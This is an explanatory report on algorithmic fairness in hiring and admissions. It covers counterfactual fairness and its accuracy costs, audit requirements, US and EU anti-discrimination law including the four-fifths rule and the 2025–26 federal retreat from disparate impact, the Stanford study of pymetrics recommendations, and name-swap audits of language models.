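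This better policy meets statistical parity. With two groups, parity imposes only one condition, which the college can satisfy with its one free choice. The best policy under parity therefore isn't dominated in this example, although parity also permits many bad policies. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a result similar to the theorem for ordinary equalised odds, so the theorem is not an objection specific to causal reasoning.

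The theorem's importance depends partly on the size of the loss. The loss is large in the simulation, but the theorem proves only that a better policy exists, and the improvement could be tiny. A policy that nearly meets a causal criterion might also lose very little.

The theorem is also limited because it assumes that stakeholders care only about results. Someone who believes that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race may not accept that extra graduates make up for violating it. The undominated policies can also treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their race, which some people would reject whatever the results. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to choose a policy directly for its expected consequences. This avoids the theorem's problem but still requires causal estimates, such as whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and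 agreement on how to weigh diversity against graduation.

### When counterfactual fairness requires a lottery

The simulation produces a lottery because the college knows so little about each applicant. Suppose a college sees only whether a test score is high or low. Out of every 100 people, 40 would get a high score in either group, 30 would get a low score in either group, 10 would get a high score only if they were in group 1, and 20 only if they were in group 2. Let h₁ and l₁ be the chances of admission for high and low scorers in group 1, and h₂ and l₂ the chances in group 2.

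1. Of the 60 people who would score high in group 2, 40 would also score high in group 1. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires h₂ = ⅔h₁ + ⅓l₁.
2. Suppose h₂ is the highest of the four chances. An average can equal the highest value only if everything in it has that value, so h₁ and l₁ both equal h₂.
3. Of the 50 people who would score high in group 1, 40 would also score high in group 2, so h₁ = 0.8h₂ + 0.2l₂. Since h₁ equals h₂, l₂ must equal h₂ as well.
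4. All four chances are the same, so the college can't use the scores. The argument also works if one of the other chances is the highest.

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a general version of this. The college may use facts that race doesn't affect. But if, among applicants who share those facts, a change of race could turn any record into any other, the college must give them all the same chance of admission. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

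The result doesn't apply if changing someone's group always has the same effect. In the first employer's model, members of group 2 get exactly 20 extra points, so the employer can use a cut-off of 50 for group 1 and 70 for group 2. This is counterfactually fair and still selects people with a high U. Predictors that use residuals rely on the assumption of a fixed shift like this to avoid the lottery. Zhou and colleagues avoid it by assuming that each person's background variables can be worked out exactly from the record.

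Nilforoshan and colleagues think fixed shifts are the exception, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. That seems right for a single test score. With a richer record, a college could estimate the background variables more precisely and might get close to counterfactual fairness without a lottery. But exact fairness would still be impossible if any record could turn into any other.

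### How much accuracy does counterfactual fairness cost?

The increase in error from requiring counterfactual fairness varies widely between data sets. On the law-school survey, Generali Lince and colleagues found that counterfactually fair predictors using a standard causal model had 5% to 9% more error than an unconstrained one. On their artificial data, the error was more than 100 times as large.

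Zhou and colleagues' formula for the minimum cost explains the second figure. In the artificial data, ability (V) runs evenly from 0 to 1. It raises the outcome by V in one group and lowers it by V in the other, so equally able people in different groups have outcomes that are 2V apart. For two groups of equal size, the minimum increase in squared error is

0.25 × the average of (2V)² = the average of V² = 1/3,

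which is a typical error of about 0.58. The unconstrained predictor had a typical error of only about 0.006, because the outcome was almost a copy of a recorded feature. Dividing 0.58 by 0.006 gives a ratio of about 100, close to the 101 that Generali Lince and colleagues measured for their own method. The predictor that used only ability did slightly worse, at 111. The huge ratio therefore reflects both a strong effect of group on the outcome and an almost perfect starting point.

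For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhou and colleagues measure loss by the probability a model gives to what actually happens. Making predictions fair raises this loss by at least the amount of information that group membership adds about the outcome once the background variables are known. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone has an 80% chance of repaying a loan in one group and a 60% chance in the other. The best fair prediction is 70% for everybody, which raises the loss by about 4%. But a lender that approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying would approve everyone under either set of predictions. What an institution loses by using fair predictions can therefore depend on whether it uses the probabilities themselves or only a cut-off.

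Some methods preserve accuracy but have other drawbacks. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) deals with models that give a set of likely answers, such as a range of grades, along with their best guess. In its tests on synthetic data, training a model to be counterfactually fair made the best guesses less accurate. The paper's method makes only the sets counterfactually fair. This preserves the accuracy of the best guesses, but the sets are moderately larger than usual, and the guesses can still depend on group.

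Because accuracy usually falls as fairness rises, a single pair of results can't show which method is better. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) suggests plotting the whole trade-off. One method then beats another if it is fairer at every level of accuracy.

These comparisons are difficult on real data because nobody knows the true counterfactuals. To test their method on law students, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the real survey and used it to generate artificial students whose counterfactuals they knew. In separate tests on synthetic data, they added random errors to the counterfactuals that the methods used. Accuracy and especially fairness tended to get worse. A developer with inaccurate counterfactuals could therefore give up all the accuracy that counterfactual fairness requires and still have an unfair model.

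The measured loss can also be misleading if the outcomes are biased. In Anthis and Veitch's experiment with measurement error, for example, the fair predictor did worse only on the biased data.

### What does an auditor need?

All of these measures require a record of each person's group, but they differ in what else an auditor must have:

| Measure | Other records | Causal assumptions | Calculation |
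|---|---|---|---|
| RD, RR, RC and OR | Decisions | None | Count selections and refusals |
| Conditional parity | Decisions and the permitted factors | None | Count within each category |
| Equalised odds | Decisions and reliable outcomes, including for people refused | None | Count within each outcome |
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Predictions, past decisions, outcomes and whatever influenced both | No hidden common causes, and overlap | Model the outcomes and past decisions |
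| Direct, indirect and spurious parts | Decisions, mediators and common causes | The role of each variable, and no hidden common causes | Estimate and combine several rates |
| Limits on counterfactual unfairness | Everything in the causal graph | The graph, but not the equations | Find the lowest and highest possible values |
| Total effect and switch rates | Everything the predictor uses, and access to the predictor | Usually the full equations | Generate counterfactual records and run the predictor on them |

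An auditor who has simulated the counterfactual records can easily calculate the switch rates that Valério and colleagues use, but most of the work is in justifying those records.

Correcting a model requires more than measuring its unfairness, but does not always require a new model. Generali Lince and colleagues' correction, for example, needs an estimate of each person's ability but no recorded outcomes. Nilforoshan and colleagues showed that a linear programme can find the best policy that meets counterfactual fairness if the possible records are finite in number and the necessary causal quantities are known. Estimating those quantities is much harder than solving the programme, so computing power is not necessarily the main obstacle.

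The requirements grow when an institution makes repeated decisions about the same people. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* studies a programme for reducing the misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, software chose whether each patient got a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor, based partly on how much pain they reported. Some groups may report less pain for cultural reasons, and the software could then underestimate their need for a counsellor.

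To estimate what a patient would have reported as a member of another group, the method must work through the weeks in order, because each week's counterfactual depends on the one before. It assumes that a patient would keep the same rank among people with a comparable history, so it needs a model of how the reports are distributed in each group. Standard quantile regression can build this, but it usually requires a separate model for each of many percentiles, which can be slow if the software tracks many health measures. Neural networks can estimate all the percentiles together. To check statistical parity in the same programme, an auditor would only need to count how often each group got a call from a counsellor.

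## Which measures do the law and audits of AI tools use?

US agencies that enforce employment law use the ratio of selection rates (RC) to measure gaps between groups, as does New York City's audit law. Courts ask a counterfactual question when they decide whether an employer treated one person worse because of race or sex, but that question changes less about the person than counterfactual fairness does.

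### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group. If a group's rate is less than four fifths of the highest, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of *adverse impact*. With two groups, an employer passes if

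s₁/s₂ ≥ 0.8,

so the rule is a threshold on RC. The first employer, with 300 and 500 selections, has an RC of 0.6 and fails. It would have needed to select 400 people from group 1 to pass.

The rule allows a difference of up to a fifth of the higher selection rate. An employer that selects 90% of group 2 can select as few as 72% of group 1, a gap of 18 percentage points, while one that selects 10% of group 2 must select at least 8% of group 1, a gap of 2 points. The first employer passes even though it rejects group 1 at 2.8 times the rate of group 2 (28% against 10%). An employer that fails the rule can also come to pass it by lowering the test's pass mark, with the same test and the same applicants.

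When the agencies published the rule, they described it as a practical way to direct their attention to serious gaps, not as a legal definition of discrimination. The EEOC couldn't have written such a definition. According to its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, it can make binding rules under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

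The guidelines themselves allow for exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap could be due to chance. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply a stricter version that requires a ratio below 0.8 and a test statistic of at least 1.96. For two groups, the statistic is

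z = (s₂ − s₁)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The first employer's z is 9.1. With 30 applicants in each group and the same rates, z would be only 1.6, so the employer would escape notice with an RC of 0.6. It would take about 47 applicants per group for this gap to count.

### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

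US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate impact* means that a practice that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage without good reason. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress wrote the idea into Title VII in 1991. A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps of such a case:

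1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a gap between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

RC helps only with the first step, and even there it isn't always enough. In the earlier example of an employer with two roles, RC was 0.6 overall, but the employer selected equal shares of both groups within each role. The gap came from who applied for which role, so a worker who challenged the selection test would have trouble showing that the test caused it. The last step also requires a causal estimate, of what the selection rates would be under a different practice. An employer can test this by trying the other practice, which isn't possible with a change of race.

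*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. The usual test is whether the employer would have acted differently if that characteristic had been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described this as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes. The test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* likewise leaves an applicant's score and schooling unchanged. This counterfactual isn't always decisive, because a worker can also win under Title VII by proving that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. In that case, the court is limited in what it can award.

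| Legal question | What the court compares | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice affect one group more? | Selection rates of the groups | RC |
| Would another practice narrow the gap? | Selection rates under the two practices | Change in RC |
| Did the employer treat this person worse because of race? | The actual decision and the one for a different race, with all else the same | Flip of the protected attribute |

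None of these is quite counterfactual fairness, which would also change whatever race had affected earlier in the person's life.

The two kinds of claim can conflict. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. Among the candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates (58%) and 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) passed, an RC of 0.54. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city had acted on the basis of race and the low RC alone was not strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

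A high RC isn't a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 black candidates passed a written test (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), for an RC of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the black candidates and 35 of the white ones, for a final RC of 1.7 in favour of black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other black candidates didn't help them. The Court's reasoning resembles the objection that equal totals can hide unfairness to particular people, although the Court applied it to a gap between group rates.

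### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary of the results. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. This is RC applied to several groups. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it.

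If a tool produces scores, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the overall median, a cut-off the employer may never use. In the first employer's causal model, the median score is 60, and 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 score above it. The audit would report a ratio of 0.67 even if the employer used a cut-off of 90, where RC is 0.33.

The audit can also use old data from other employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example calculation seems to merge all positions, even when the data come from several employers. They also cite a study by Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance* (2024), that found little compliance, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits.

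### Indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law makes a similar distinction between *direct* and *indirect* discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives use similar wording for sex, age and religion. A claimant can use statistics to show the disadvantage but doesn't have to, and no directive sets a threshold like four fifths.

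Without a threshold, judges must decide how large a gap has to be to count. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), two women challenged a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The ratio of these rates is 0.89, so the rule would pass the four-fifths test, but women were 1.38 times as likely as men to lack protection. The European Court of Justice said that the 1985 figures did not appear to show a considerable disparity, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for long enough. The House of Lords later found the gap large enough because it had persisted, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

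Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" let a claimant compare their treatment with a hypothetical person's, so they don't need to find a real colleague of another race in the same position. As in American cases, the rest of the situation stays the same in the comparison.

The EU's AI Act lists systems for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk. It requires their developers to examine training data for possible biases but doesn't specify whether to use selection rates, error rates or counterfactuals.

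### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US federal policy has turned against disparate impact since 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025 to end its use as a basis for liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). He told agencies to give such cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Title VII didn't change, but the EEOC decided to stop investigating disparate-impact claims. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the agency's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases.

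In February 2026, the EEOC's chair asked the Justice Department whether the agency's interpretation of disparate impact was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June that it was not. The office argued mainly that an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal rates has a reason to choose people by race until the rates look right, as New Haven did when it discarded its exam. The government can't force employers to discriminate, so on this view it can't pressure them into it either.

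The opinion therefore treats a gap between groups only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and it narrows each step of a case:

- *Causation.* Workers must show that the specific practice caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- *Business necessity.* The employer only has to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
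- *Alternatives.* The worker's proposed alternative must work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, that isn't enough.

The argument about incentives is partly convincing, because RC improves whether an employer fixes a bad test or selects by race. The opinion's concern about the burden on employers is also reasonable, because under the guidelines an employer whose process has an adverse impact should show that the process predicts or measures job performance. The guidelines list 19 to 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

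But the opinion's requirement of likely intent is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The lower courts had found that the company didn't intend to discriminate, and the Supreme Court still ruled against it, because the law was aimed at consequences as well as motives. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. This may explain why the company was a good target, but the Court gave a different reason for its ruling.

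The dispute matters for AI because software can produce a gap between groups that nobody intended. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. She thinks the legal test for a tool should remain whether it measures what the job requires. If workers instead had to show likely intent, an employer could defend an opaque model's decision more easily than the decision of a manager whose emails could be used as evidence.

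The government has since acted on the opinion, although not consistently:

- On 24 June 2026, a White House office renewed the record-keeping requirements under the guidelines until June 2029, without changes, as DirectEmployers (2026) reports.
- In July, the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.
- In the same month, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, notes that the agency has required them since 1966.
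- In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

Also in October, the EEOC sent a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes this as a sign that the agency is close to abandoning them. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the withdrawal would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. There were no reports of a final withdrawal by early December 2026, so the four-fifths rule was still in the federal regulations.

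Withdrawing it would not end disparate-impact cases, because the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts and Title VII still contains the three steps. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick notes that workers can still bring such claims themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in their defence, so courts will probably have to decide how much of the older approach still applies.

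### The Montgomery County admissions case

The Supreme Court may soon decide what counts as harm to a group in claims of intentional discrimination. On 19 October 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about admission to four selective middle schools in Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the district changed its policy to consider poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students then fell. Under a later version, pupils who score high enough on standardised tests enter a lottery, but those from wealthier schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores.

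A group of parents claims that the district designed the policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls it a colour-blind lottery. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans' share of the pupils admitted was no lower than their share of the applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether challengers of a policy that is neutral on its face must show this kind of group-level harm.

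The lower courts' comparison is equivalent to the extended chance, a measure described earlier. If a group makes up a share w of the applicants and has a selection rate of s₁, and the overall selection rate is s, then the group's share of the places is w × s₁/s. Dividing this by w gives s₁/s. The group is under-represented exactly when s₁/s is below 1, that is, when its selection rate is below the overall rate.

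The answer can depend on the baseline. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants for 100 places belong to the targeted group. The group got 50 places under the old policy and gets 32 under the new one. Its members also make up 45 of the 100 applicants with the highest scores.

| Baseline | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 32% of places, 30% of applicants | 1.07 |
| Places under the old policy | 32 places, previously 50 | 0.64 |
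| Share of the top 100 scorers | 32 places, 45 top scorers | 0.71 |

Against the applicant pool, the group is not worse off than others, but the new policy still costs it 18 places. The parents argue that with the first baseline, a government could set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its motives. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, agrees that the lower courts' approach would permit deliberate discrimination against Asians and other minorities. (Somin's wife was a lawyer for the parents in a similar case in Virginia, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2024.)

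The parents' point seems logically sound. A group can be selected at the same rate as everyone else, or at a higher rate, and still include people who lost a place because of their race. But the other two baselines also have problems. The old policy may have been unfair, so a fall from 50 places to 32 doesn't prove discrimination, and test scores may partly reflect the advantages of wealthier schools.

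A flip test wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the policy doesn't use an applicant's race directly. The parents' claim is about the people who wrote the policy. Under *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), once challengers prove that race was a motive, the government can defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without that motive. Neither admission rates nor a causal model of the applicants can settle this counterfactual, because it is about the school board's purpose.

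If the parents win, they will still have to prove that motive, because the Court is deciding only whether their lawsuit can continue.

### The Stanford study of hiring algorithms

The choice of which data to pool matters as much in audits of software. Bommasani and colleagues, several of them at Stanford University, studied real recommendations by pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions, from December 2018 to December 2022.

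Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, altruism and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend", and an employer was unlikely to look further at anyone below. The researchers counted recommended applicants as selected, because they couldn't see whom employers hired.

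When they pooled all the positions, every group passed the four-fifths rule:

| Group | Share recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

They then examined each position separately, as the guidelines do for a single employer's jobs. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and corrected for the number of tests. Adverse impact, judged by the four-fifths rule together with the significance test, appeared against black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions tested and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883. The affected positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group in each of these positions, another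 11,513 applications from black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The average gap in the affected positions was therefore 29 percentage points for black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants.

An invented example shows how a pooled figure can hide such gaps:

| | Group 1 recommended | Group 2 recommended | RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse role | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 1.5 |
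| Finance role | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both together | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 1 |

The pooled audit finds perfect parity, even though the model for the finance role disadvantages group 1 and the model for the warehouse role disadvantages group 2. Gains in one role don't help people who applied for the other. Because of Simpson's paradox, pooling can also hide gaps that all run in the same direction, or create a gap where every role treats the groups alike. Auditors therefore need the figures for each role.

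Looking at each position separately means using smaller samples, which makes chance gaps more likely. Without the correction for multiple tests, 136 of the 772 positions showed adverse impact against black applicants. If there had been no real gaps, a threshold of 1.96 would have flagged about 19 positions in that direction, or somewhat more because the test compares each group with the group that did best. Chance can therefore explain only a small part of the 136 findings.

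A more serious limitation is that about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate how many people were affected, because they couldn't count affected people whose race they didn't know or test positions with too few applicants whose race was known. The selection rates could also be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

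The study also can't show that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. The researchers didn't know which applicants would have done the job well, whether the games predicted performance, or whether another model would have worked as well with a smaller gap. They go further in their plain-language account, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, where they write that such tools increase racial bias. Showing an increase would require comparing the tools' results with the choices the same employers would have made without the software, and the data don't include those choices.

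Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than one would expect if the models had judged independently. Parity measures wouldn't reveal this, because it could happen equally often in every group. To see whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models. Each would have got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Unlike counterfactuals about an applicant's race, these were easy to obtain, because the software always gives the same game results the same score.

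### Changing the name on a résumé

Auditors can vary what an employer sees about an applicant, such as a name. In a *name-swap audit*, they send out or score copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, which might suggest a black or a white applicant, or a woman or a man. Because the auditor chooses the names at random, any systematic difference in the results comes from the names.

Researchers used this method on human recruiters long before language models. Kline and colleagues ran the largest such study of US employers, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed. Between 2019 and 2021, Kline's team sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. Employers responded to roughly 25% of applications with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively black names. The ratio of these rates is 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule, although the experiment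 shows that names alone caused the gap. Employers can therefore pass the rule even when disparate treatment is widespread.

To audit a language model, the auditor gives it the same résumé many times under different names and asks for a score or a decision. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower scores. These differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off.

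Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that an instruction to avoid bias removed the gaps in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Wherever gaps appeared, the models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models also reacted to subtler clues, such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of this.

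The two studies disagree about black men, possibly because they used different models, prompts or résumés. All the models they tested are now old, so neither study shows how current ones behave. Together, the studies suggest that an auditor should test a tool with the instructions and job descriptions the employer uses, because a tool that shows no bias on a prompt without them may show bias when they are added.

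Even a perfect name-swap audit doesn't measure everything that counterfactual fairness requires. Suppose a model gives applicants 10 points for each year of relevant experience, plus 4 points if their name suggests group 1. An applicant from group 1 has 3 years of experience but would have had 4 years if they had been in group 2, because fewer employers would have turned them away.

| | Experience | Name suggests | Rating |
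|---|---|---|---|
| Actual applicant | 3 years | Group 1 | 34 |
| Name swap | 3 years | Group 2 | 30 |
| Full counterfactual | 4 years | Group 2 | 40 |

The name swap shows a 4-point advantage for group 1, while the full counterfactual shows a 6-point disadvantage. Both results are correct, because the two tests measure different things. The name swap measures how the model responds to the name, which is close to disparate treatment. The full counterfactual also includes the effects of what happened before the person applied, and it depends on an assumption about their experience that the audit can't check.

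The name swap may also miss some of the model's response to race. If the résumé still mentions a college or club that suggests the applicant's original group, the model may rely on that. The auditor could change these details too, but would then have to decide which of them only signal group membership and which reflect the applicant's skills. A name may also suggest social class to the model, as it may to human recruiters.

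Some tools use no names or similar details that an auditor could swap. The pymetrics models scored only how people played games, so changing a person's name would not have changed any recommendation, even for the positions with large gaps between groups.
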